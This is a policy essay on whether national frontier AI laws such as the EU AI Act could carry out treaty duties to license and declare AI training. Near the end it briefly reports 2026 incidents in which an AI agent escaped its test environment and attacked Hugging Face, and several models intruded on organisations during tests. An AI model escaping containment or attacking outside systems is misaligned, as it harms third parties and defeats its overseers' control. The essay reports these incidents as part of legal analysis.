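# Using existing frontier AI laws to carry out treaty duties to license and declare AI development

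## What a licensing treaty would require of states, and how treaty duties become national law

A licensing treaty for frontier AI would require each state to forbid the development of frontier models on its territory without official permission, and to tell the other parties what development is under way there. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a small number of companies train them on thousands of specialised chips. No treaty in force obliges any state to license this work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the international efforts so far, including the G7's Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, and notes that many rest on voluntary commitments or broadly worded principles.

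Drafts of stricter agreements exist, though, and some national laws resemble parts of what those agreements would need. The European Union, California, New York and China already require some AI developers to notify an authority, register, or publish or file documents. Whether a state could use such laws to carry out a licensing treaty depends on what the treaty requires and how its duties become binding on companies.

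A licence is permission that a company must obtain from a public authority before it can lawfully carry out an activity. The authority may refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. A declaration is a statement by a state to the other parties, or to the treaty's organisation, about activities under its jurisdiction.

### Why a treaty needs national law

A treaty binds the states that join it, not the companies in them. If a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou trained a model without a licence the treaty required, it would break no rule that applied to it unless its own state had already turned the treaty's ban into national law. Lawyers call such laws implementing legislation.

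The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to perform their treaties in good faith (Article 26) and bars them from using domestic law to justify a failure to perform (Article 27). The one exception, in Article 46, is for a state whose consent to the treaty manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. A state that has joined a licensing treaty is therefore in breach if its parliament votes down the licensing bill, even though no one has broken domestic law. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states through settled practice.

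In some countries, courts apply a self-executing treaty directly once the state has ratified it, without implementing legislation. The Netherlands does this for treaty provisions clear enough to bind everyone. In the United Kingdom, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament passes an Act. The United States applies some treaties directly but not others. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court declined to enforce a treaty duty that it read as a promise of future action by the political branches. Courts would almost certainly decline to enforce a licensing duty too. A clause under which each party "shall prohibit" unlicensed training does not specify which office takes applications, the test for granting them or the penalty for violations, so a judge would have very little to apply.

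International lawyers also distinguish duties of result, which require a state to achieve an outcome, from duties of conduct, which require it to make an effort towards one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that contains both. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt development towards AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. Parties to the treaty must not permit any entity within their jurisdiction to train AI above a fixed limit. That reads like a duty of result, although a government's lawyer could argue that a state does not "permit" what it never knew about. For small stocks of chips, parties have only a duty of conduct, which is to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales.

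Scher and colleagues say they are not versed in international law, so a reader cannot infer much from their exact wording. The difference between a duty to make an effort and a duty to guarantee an outcome still matters to a legislature. A state can show effort with a competent office and a budget, but to guarantee an outcome it needs a prohibition, inspectors and the power to shut down a facility.

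### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a working model

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a precedent for applying treaty duties to a large private industry. It bans chemical weapons but lets companies make and use toxic chemicals for other purposes, under supervision. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers it. Two of its articles contain most of the duties that states must carry out through national law.

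*Article VI* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, governs the activities that the convention permits. Each state must adopt "the necessary measures" to ensure that people on its territory make, hold, transfer and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. It must also open plants to verification. The strictest rules apply to Schedule 1 chemicals, which require on-site inspection and monitoring instruments that stay at the plant. Schedules 2 and 3 require data monitoring and on-site verification. Each state must declare its chemicals and facilities within 30 days after the convention takes effect for it, and must then make a declaration every year. According to the verification annex on the same site, a state that plans a "single small-scale facility" for Schedule 1 chemicals must declare it at least 180 days before operations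 begin, and must give the same notice of planned changes.

These duties fall on governments rather than companies, but a government cannot declare within 30 days what its chemical firms have never had to report to it. Article VI therefore presupposes a domestic duty on firms to report before the state's own deadline. The United States was late in imposing this duty. The convention took effect for it in April 1997, and Congress passed an implementing statute in 1998. The regulations that applied the convention's requirements to American commercial entities appeared in the Federal Register (1999), the government's official journal, on December 30, 1999, about two years and seven months after the initial declaration was due. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, the lack of regulations did not excuse missing that deadline.

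*Article VII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids to states, and to enact penal legislation to that end. That legislation must also cover the state's nationals abroad. Each party must set up or designate a National Authority, the office that deals with the OPCW and the other parties, and must inform the OPCW of the laws it has passed. According to an OPCW paper on the article, the sanctions can be criminal or administrative, so prison is not required. The same paper quotes model wording that repeats the convention's list of prohibitions almost verbatim but begins with "No person shall". Much of implementing legislation consists of applying the convention's prohibitions on states to persons in this way.

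The OPCW's *National Implementation Framework* separates measures common to all parties, such as the penal law and the National Authority, from those that each state works out for itself based on its security situation, chemical industry and other local facts. The OPCW's general guidance calls a review of existing legislation an important first step, because the measures still missing may be "very few or quite extensive". An OPCW checklist for legislators matches treaty provisions to what the national law should contain, including penalties, reporting on transfers, and a legal basis for more detailed regulations later.

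Neither article mentions a licence, but Australia's Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act (Australian Government, 1994) sets up a permit system. Its sections on permits cover applications, grants, conditions, variation, renewal, revocation and the review of decisions. A separate division covers notifications. Further parts provide for record keeping, national inspectors, and a Director who may seek information from companies so that Australia can make its declarations. India's government instead proposed that everyone engaged in relevant activities be required to register with an authority, according to the statement attached to its implementing bill (Indian Kanoon). The National Authority would also check declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness before India sent them abroad.

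So one state can carry out a treaty with a permit system and another with a register, and both may comply. If an AI treaty itself required prior permission, states would have less choice. They could still decide which office grants the permission, but a register alone would not be enough.

### Training compute as the trigger

AI law has no equivalent of chemical law's lists of named substances, so the drafts mostly use training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into producing a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. The total is the product of four quantities: the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the running time in seconds.

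Scher and colleagues give the example of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each chip can perform roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second in a low-precision number format. At half that speed, the 16 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years.

Training compute is useful for licensing because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Scher and colleagues would rather regulate by what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use compute as the available proxy. Scholefield and colleagues likewise call compute thresholds a "necessary if imperfect" tool, and they record a dispute over whether to count only the first round of training or also later refinement and the computation spent on running the model. The unit also needs a definition,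 since Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, counts 32-bit operations, whereas Scher and colleagues count 16-bit equivalents or the raw total, whichever is higher. A national law that copied the treaty's number without its counting rule could cover a different set of models.

### Six questions to put to a national law

Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a ban above one compute threshold and regulation above a lower one. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty, under which development above a threshold may continue only while auditors find the risk acceptable. The MIRI draft would ban the largest training runs and allow a band of smaller ones under supervision. None of the three proposals requires a national licence by that name, but the domestic duties they would place on states come close to licensing. These duties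 can be grouped under six questions.

1. Who is covered? All three drafts reach past companies that sell AI products. Miotti's applies to civilian and military development alike, and Scholefield and colleagues want the public sector included. Scher and colleagues cover the state's own training runs as well as everyone else's. Owners of large chip clusters come in too, because the state has to declare the hardware. If a developer falls outside the national law, the state has no hold over its work and may not even know of it. Coverage also has to keep pace with the treaty. Miotti's parties would review the ban threshold at least once a year, and in the MIRI draft the head of the treaty body could change the limits at once, for thirty days, where delay would be a security risk. A number fixed in a statute could put the state in breach before its parliament next sat.

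2. Does the authority know before training begins? Under the MIRI draft a state must report each supervised run to the treaty body before it starts, with all training code, all training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The state can only pass on what the developer has already handed over. Miotti's parties must be able to stop a run before or immediately after it crosses the limit, which is hard to do without warning. Scholefield and colleagues would have cloud companies report how much computation their customers consume, a second source if a developer keeps quiet. Early knowledge matters because, as Scher and colleagues argue, once a dangerous model exists governments have to control its use as well as its training, and that takes more invasive measures.

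3. Is permission needed? Here the drafts differ most. In the MIRI text, supervised training may not begin until inspectors from the United States and China, physically present at the site, have approved it in writing. (The commentary on that article describes the same band as "reporting but not approval", which contradicts the text.) Miotti would make developers show that they are following the required safeguards. Under the conditional treaty, work goes on unless an audit goes badly. Scholefield and colleagues also report an earlier proposal, by Trager and others, for licences in the full sense, with cloud companies able to refuse service to a firm that has none. A notification lets the developer start while officials are still reading. A permission requirement makes it wait, so an understaffed authority delays the training run instead of missing it. The MIRI version adds a complication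 for the legislature: national law would have to make a company's right to train depend on the signatures of foreign officials.

4. Can the authority inspect? Scholefield and colleagues want public bodies to examine models during development with "grey or white box" access, which means seeing some or all of a model's internal workings as well as its answers. The MIRI draft provides for inspectors on site, copies of the model at intermediate stages, and access to a suspected location within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection. A state whose officials need a week to get a warrant could not meet that deadline. Without powers of this kind, what the state declares to other governments is only the company's own account of itself.

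5. Can the authority stop the work and punish violations? Miotti's parties must prepare emergency plans for halting a training run or withdrawing public access to a model, and must test them regularly. In the conditional treaty the states bear ultimate responsibility for pausing development. The MIRI draft makes each party halt any run it discovers above the limits. It also requires a domestic agency with power to penalise prohibited research, and new or amended statutes where the agency lacks that power. Stopping and punishing are separate powers, and a law may well grant only one of them. A fine after the event deters some developers, but it does not interrupt a run that is already under way.

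6. May the state report abroad? Miotti would have governments disclose the amount and location of large concentrations of hardware to international authorities, and report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council. Under the MIRI draft each state files a register of its chip clusters within 120 days and updates it every 90. The treaty body passes what it learns about declared training runs to Washington and Beijing. Much of this is commercially valuable, and some of it would be secret for military reasons. A national authority may hold every fact that the treaty calls for and still be unable to declare it, if the statute under which it collected the information forbids officials to share it with a foreign government.

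## Disclosure, notification, registration and licensing: what separates them

Statutes use words such as "registration" and "authorisation" loosely, so a scheme's name does not reliably show whether it requires permission. In the European Union, a telecoms company can hold an "authorisation" without any official having approved it. In the United States, a laboratory that wants to keep anthrax must "register", and the government can refuse. A state that wants to know whether its AI law meets a treaty duty to license therefore has to check what happens to a company that goes ahead without approval.

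1. Waiting. The company may not start until the authority has answered or a set period has ended.
2. Refusal. The authority can say no by its own decision, even to a company that has filled in every form correctly.
3. Unlawfulness. A company that starts without clearance breaks the law by starting, even if it hides nothing and harms nobody.

Nearly every reporting law penalizes failure to report, which is different from banning an activity without clearance. A company that forgot to file can file late and pay a fine, and the activity it should have reported was lawful throughout. Under a licensing law, the company breaks the law by carrying out the activity without a license.

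Disclosure has none of these features. A company publishes information about its work, or gives it to officials, and carries on. Notification is disclosure to a particular authority about a particular activity. The company may still proceed unless the legislature adds a standstill, which bans it from proceeding until the authority answers or a deadline passes. Registration puts a company or a model on an official list. It can have all of the features or none, depending on whether a company may operate without being on the list and whether officials can refuse to list it. A licence, which lawyers also call prior authorisation, has all of them.

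### Hard cases from other fields

Telecoms is the clearest example of a scheme that sounds stricter than it is. Under the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018, a company may have to notify the national regulator before it offers most services, but it need not wait for a decision. The regulator can later fine the company and, after serious or repeated breaches, bar it from continuing, but cannot refuse it permission to start.

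Merger control is harder to classify, because the two best-known systems differ on whether the regulator can refuse a merger. American companies planning a large merger must notify two federal agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days. Closing the deal early is unlawful and carries a daily penalty. But the agencies cannot forbid the merger themselves and must persuade a court to block it, so the American system is notification with a standstill. In the EU, the European Commission can prohibit a merger by its own decision, which makes the procedure in effect a licensing system. In 2018 the Commission fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million for acting on a takeover before clearance, even though it had since approved the takeover. A court later slightly reduced the fine.

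A register that officials can remove a firm from falls between disclosure and licensing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, gives the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC can revoke a company's registration, which effectively ends public trading in its shares. But when a company registers, the SEC checks whether it has told investors what they need to know, not whether its shares are worth buying, so a risky company can register if it describes its risks accurately. An AI register built on this model would admit a dangerous training run as long as the developer described it truthfully.

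Anderljung and colleagues also mention the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers anthrax and other dangerous pathogens and toxins. Holders must register, follow handling rules, and undergo security risk assessments and inspections. This register is a licensing system because the government can deny registration and unregistered possession is a crime.

Approval by silence resembles a licence in that the applicant must wait and the regulator may refuse, but the applicant may proceed if the regulator does not act by a deadline. In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold. Starting earlier is unlawful, but after 30 days the trial can go ahead even if nobody at the agency has read the application. The EU's Services Directive of 2006 treats silence as consent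 for many service businesses, but lets member states depart from that rule for an overriding reason of public interest. Preventing dangerous AI training would presumably qualify.

Nuclear reactors are a clear example of licensing, at the other end of the range. US law forbids anyone to operate a reactor without a licence, and a wilful breach is a crime. A company also needs permission before it starts building. Otherwise, the regulator would be reviewing a finished plant on which the owner had already spent billions of dollars. Under the older procedure, the company needs one permit to build and a second licence to operate. Since 1989 it has been able to apply for both together.

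AI has a similar split between training a model and releasing it. Anderljung and colleagues treat a licence to deploy as the more familiar kind, close to drug approval, but doubt that it would be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release and developers use models internally or test them on small groups long before the public sees them. They cite experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights. The treaty drafts discussed above regulate training, so a law that licensed only the release of models would not cover it.

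### A licence without a licensing law

Events in the United States in the summer of 2026 are hard to classify under these definitions. An executive order had set up a formally voluntary testing programme for frontier models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department then used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next one. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The export controls applied only to foreigners, according to Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, but Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by cutting off everyone.

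Critics with different politics called the arrangement a licence. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it "a licensing system in disguise", and the liberal Center for American Progress also saw it as de facto licensing. Dean Ball, who had helped to draft the administration's AI strategy, complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the officials who were in effect granting permission, knew what a company had to do to obtain it.

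They had a point about those two companies, which obeyed when the government said no. But the arrangement would fail as a way of carrying out a treaty, because no standing rule obliged a developer to wait. While defying an export-control order would have been unlawful, releasing a model without taking part in the tests was lawful, so the next company could have released its model before any official objected. The arrangement would also fail because the government applied pressure at release, after training was over.

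### What "license", "regulate" and "declare" each demand

Existing treaties use these terms for different duties. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, is the strictest. Article 7 requires each party to have "a system of licensing" for nuclear installations and to prohibit their operation without a licence. It also requires inspection and enforcement, including the suspension or revocation of licences. A state that required notification of reactors but did not prohibit unlicensed operation would be in breach, however good its notification system.

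The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, lets each state party choose how to regulate arms brokers. Article 10 requires parties to take measures "to regulate brokering", which may include requiring brokers to register or to obtain written authorisation before they operate. A state can meet a duty to "declare", as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, using company reports alone.

The table applies the verbs to the schemes above, on the assumption that each covered frontier training instead of its real subject.

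| Scheme | Must the company wait? | Can the authority refuse? | Is starting without clearance unlawful? | Would it meet a duty to license? | Would it meet a duty to regulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of a safety report | No | No | No | No | Arguably |
| EU telecoms authorisation | No | No, but it can bar a firm later | No | No | Yes |
| SEC registration | Until the filing takes effect | Only for poor disclosure | Yes | No | Yes |
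| US merger notification | Yes | Only through a court | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| EU merger control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US drug trials | Yes, 30 days | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the treaty demands express approval | Yes |
| Select-agent register | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reactor licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US pressure on AI releases, 2026 | Only in practice | In practice | No general rule | No | Doubtful |

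Two entries could be classified differently. A government could argue that American merger control amounts to licensing, because the state can still block the deal and it hardly matters whether an agency or a judge signs the order. But if the agencies run out of time or lose in court, the merger closes without anyone having permitted it. Approval by silence has a milder form of the same problem, and it would certainly not satisfy the MIRI draft, which requires written approval.

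The table has no column for "declare" because declaring is not on the same scale as the other terms. A state could make a full declaration under a law that only requires reporting, if that law has a clause on international sharing, but might be unable to declare anything under a strict licensing law with a secrecy rule. A state that must both license and declare needs to check its law for each duty separately.

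### The argument for licensing

Whether licensing frontier AI is a good idea is a separate question. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues reserved licences for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and thought that requiring them for the models of that time might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. The case for going further rests on three premises.

The first argument for licensing is that some harms cannot be undone once a model is out. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on several websites, and no regulator could have recalled them. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article published by Common Dreams in October 2026, makes a related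 argument from company law. It says society limits shareholders' losses to their investment because insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay for the damage a company does. Nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards, so the article concludes that the state must act beforehand, through licences, independent testing and legal authority to halt the work.

The best objection comes from the Mint editorial. The top Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, and most are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Holding back an American model therefore gains only "months, or a year at most". This is a strong objection to one country licensing alone, but a much weaker one to a treaty that China has joined, because such a treaty is meant to restrain the followers as well as the leader. Even a few months can be useful. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*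 describes how, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in the spring of 2026 because of its hacking abilities, a group of large companies used the time to patch the vulnerabilities the model had found.

The second premise is that developers cannot be trusted to judge whether their own models are safe, because they have spent heavily on them and have a financial interest in concluding that they are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reviews how tobacco and oil companies misrepresented what they knew about their products' harms while lawmakers were deciding what to do, though it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software library service, and has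 not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the law requires, so it is weak evidence of bad faith, but better evidence that a regulator who relies on companies to report will miss incidents.

An outsider can check a developer's claims without a licensing system. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposes a middle course of government examinations, audits by accredited private verifiers, and confidential quarterly disclosures on how far a company has automated its own research. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the same group, says that private assurers cannot replace the government's authority to act. The premise that developers should not judge themselves therefore supports independent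 examination backed by the state, but not licensing. Licensing also requires the premise that the harm could be irreversible, which explains why the examination must happen before the developer proceeds.

The third premise is that a government can credibly promise other states restraint only if it can refuse its own companies permission. Suppose it promises its rivals that nobody on its territory will exceed a compute limit without permission. If its officials can only read companies' reports, the promise is a forecast of what the companies will choose to do, and the rivals will treat it as one.

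A legislature can carry out an absolute treaty prohibition without licensing, by passing a statute that bans all training above a limit. Such a ban still needs inspectors and penalties. Licensing becomes necessary when the treaty lets some runs go ahead under conditions, because someone then has to decide whether each run meets them. The treaty drafts discussed above all allow some runs on this basis.

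### The argument for disclosure

Those who prefer disclosure mostly accept that frontier AI may be dangerous, but they object that a licensing office needs criteria for granting or refusing a license, and that there is too little evidence to write them. The main reference for this view is the California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. The report takes no position on any legislation, however, and its recommendations are consistent with licensing later. In it, Bommasani and colleagues borrow the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report: rules made early may turn out useless or unnecessary, while waiting for proof may leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk at all. They recommend policies that produce evidence, an approach they sum up as "trust but verify".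 Companies would publish information about their models, outsiders would evaluate them, whistleblowers would have protection, and someone would collect reports of harm after release.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, John Bailey reaches a similar position. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. Carpenter (2024), a scholar of drug regulation, explains why FDA-style approval fits frontier AI badly. He defines approval regulation as a system in which a government licence depends on experiments that the applicant must carry out. Everybody knows what a drug is and what a trial of it should measure, but a frontier model is difficult even to define as a product, and nobody can put sensible probabilities on some of the harms.

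One reply is that thin evidence is no better a reason to permit than to refuse. Bommasani and colleagues themselves write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage it would do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 essay, warns against holding regulation to too high a standard of proof. But the essay defends regulation that brings transparency and accountability, which the disclosure side already wants, so it gives the licensing side only limited support.

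A better reply is that a licence can depend on the developer's conduct rather than on predictions of what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues suggest conditions that an inspector can check today, such as adequate security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. The evidence of danger has grown since 2025, as the Mythos episode indicates, but the science of measurement has not obviously kept up. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, published in July 2026, Bailey (2026) still found that the United States had no reliable way to measure frontier risk. Licensing based on conduct therefore looks feasible now, but requiring proof of safety would probably mean refusing everybody. Ball predicted that, under the American arrangement, every request for general release will be refused until a standard exists.

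Bailey also found no institution built to measure frontier risk or act on it, which raises the objection about expertise. According to Ball, the government hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run its AI testing centre and fired him within days, and much of the centre's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order during the crisis. Anderljung and colleagues had warned that regulators who know less than the companies they supervise tend to end up serving them.

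Governments' lack of expertise is a valid objection to licensing, but it applies to disclosure too, because somebody has to read the reports and notice what is missing. An incompetent disclosure office lets everything through, while an incompetent licensing office delays harmless work or gives dangerous work official approval. *Radical Optionality* sensibly recommends introducing reporting duties and information-gathering powers first, so that governments can build the expertise they lack. That works if there is time, but a treaty with a fixed date of entry into force would not allow much.

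The last objection is that licences protect incumbents. A large company can pay for lawyers and withstand a delay of some months, but a start-up may not be able to do either. In *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, Pethokoukis calls the informal American review of 2026 dicey for a wealthy company and impossible for a start-up with an open model. Much of the harm he describes comes from the secrecy of that review, and published criteria with a deadline would reduce that harm. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose subsidies for smaller companies.

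How serious this objection is depends on the threshold. By the arithmetic of the 16-chip example above, a company would need 1,600 such chips, worth about $50 million at 2025 prices, to reach 10^26 FLOP in two years. Nearly all companies with that much hardware could afford to apply for a licence. The objection would be serious if the threshold were 10^22 FLOP, which the original 16 chips could easily reach, because small companies and university laboratories would then need licences.

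Ball also argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for any single licensing body to handle, and that giving one body control over such a fundamental technology would invite political pressure. The free-market James Madison Institute cites China, where, by its account, a light registration scheme became a licence once officials began to withhold approval. A treaty licence could be much narrower than the one Ball has in mind. It would cover only whether a particular training run stays within agreed limits, and leave fraud, bias and copyright to other laws. Favouritism would still be a danger, and the Center for American Progress wants disclosure of any restriction, judicial review and even congressional overrides. Judicial review is compatible with a licence as long as training waits for the court's decision.

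### Good policy and treaty compliance

Only one of these premises, the one about promises to other states, concerns compliance. The rest concern whether licensing does more good than harm, and a state should raise them before it joins the treaty or while it is negotiating the text. A government persuaded by Bailey or Carpenter could insist on a treaty that said "regulate", and then carry it out with transparency rules and audits.

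Once a state has agreed by treaty to license AI development, the same objections bear on how it designs the licensing system. Thin evidence is a reason to keep the detailed criteria in regulations that officials can revise quickly. The effect on small companies is a reason to set fees and thresholds carefully, where the treaty allows. These objections don't excuse a failure to license, because domestic difficulties are no defence under the Vienna Convention. An AI treaty might well copy Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires each party to give its regulator adequate competence, money and staff. A shortage of experts could then itself be a breach.

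Complying with a duty to license is different from regulating AI well. A state with exemplary transparency laws, honest companies and first-rate auditors would still breach the duty if a developer could lawfully start a large training run without permission. A slow, secretive licensing office that was open to favours could satisfy it, as long as nobody trained without the office's permission. Negotiators who want the office to be competent and fair would have to write that into the treaty.

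## The EU AI Act's duty to notify models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of the largest AI models they develop. The Commission interprets the Act as often requiring this notice before training begins. Companies can proceed without waiting for an answer. The Act also lets the Commission restrict or remove models on the European market.

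The Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, left the notification procedure unchanged. Its most significant change, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment.

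### From the compute threshold to the public list

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under Article 51, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the consolidated text, such a model is classed as "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once total training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can amend that number by a delegated act, which does not require a new statute. But Parliament and the member states get time to object, so the EU could not use this route to follow an overnight change of limits like the one the MIRI draft allows.

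The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission "without delay", and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition.

Along with the notice, the developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission's guidelines confine this argument to the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), so a promise to use the model carefully would not be enough. The Commission must reject an argument it finds too weak, and the model then remains classified as posing systemic risk. Rejection only denies the developer an exemption from the extra duties, and the developer can continue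 training throughout.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it. This covers models that a developer should have notified the Commission about but did not. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Finally, the Commission must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Article 52 sets no deadline for the list, and it is unclear whether one has been published yet. Even a complete list would be of limited use to other treaty parties, because it would name models but not training runs under way.

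### Estimating compute before training

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely on developers being able to estimate training compute in advance. The guidelines say that training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Developers should therefore estimate the cumulative compute before starting a large run and notify the Commission if it is above the threshold, according to the law firm Steptoe. The notice has to include the estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

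As a rule of thumb under the guidelines, Steptoe explains, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model had systemic risk, the new one is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the extra duties for models with systemic risk would apply if the modification used more than 10^25 FLOP.

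A large training run can finish within the two-week notification limit. In the 16-chip example above, each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second in practice. At that speed, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in just under 12 days, while 100,000 chips would reach it in about 28 hours and 10^26 FLOP in just under 12 days. A company that decided on such a run the day before starting it could therefore notify the Commission after the run was over and claim to have met the two-week limit, although the words "without delay" would count against it.

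Companies normally reserve that many chips long in advance, so the Commission should usually receive notice before training starts. But the deadline depends on when the developer knew what it was going to train, and the developer has the best evidence of that. Article 52 alone would not enable a state to promise the advance reports that the MIRI draft requires. The state would also have to require developers to give notice a fixed period before training and to include the training code and data.

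Another weakness of the guidelines as a basis for a treaty duty is that they are the Commission's interpretation of the Act and do not bind the courts. If a developer challenged the duty to notify before training, the EU's Court of Justice would decide what Article 52 means.

### Duties that continue after the notice

Article 55 places four further duties on the developer of a model with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from the model's development. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intrusion and theft.

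The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission endorsed in August 2025, sets out more detailed commitments. Its Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to write a framework for keeping systemic risks at an acceptable level and to notify the AI Office of it. Before placing a model on the market, they must also send the AI Office a Model Report, which they must keep current. According to Steptoe, incident reporting covers the model's whole life. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the code.

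The Model Report resembles a licence application because the company sets out the model's risks and safeguards before release. But the company can release the model the day after it submits the report, without hearing from the AI Office. Companies that have not signed the code must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance "for assessment by the Commission". Article 55 does not require them to hold back the model during that assessment, so the Act does not require them to get permission either.

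### Models that nobody has released

The Act is a product law, and most of its duties attach to "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. The Act also defines a provider as someone who develops a model "and places it on the market", and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52* shows. On a literal reading, a company in the middle of its first training run has no general-purpose model and is not yet a provider.

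The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 52 supports this reading because it requires developers to notify once they know the threshold "will be met", when they will often still be training the model. Article 55 also supports it by referring to risks that stem from development.

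Events in the summer of 2026 created a practical dispute over whether the Act covers models during development and testing. In July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had intruded on three organisations during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argued that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards against any provider that suffers a loss of control affecting the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher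 in Brussels, said there is no clear consensus.

*EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that the research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This exception probably does not help the Commission much, because it concerns temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an agent's escape from a laboratory is hard to describe as such a test.

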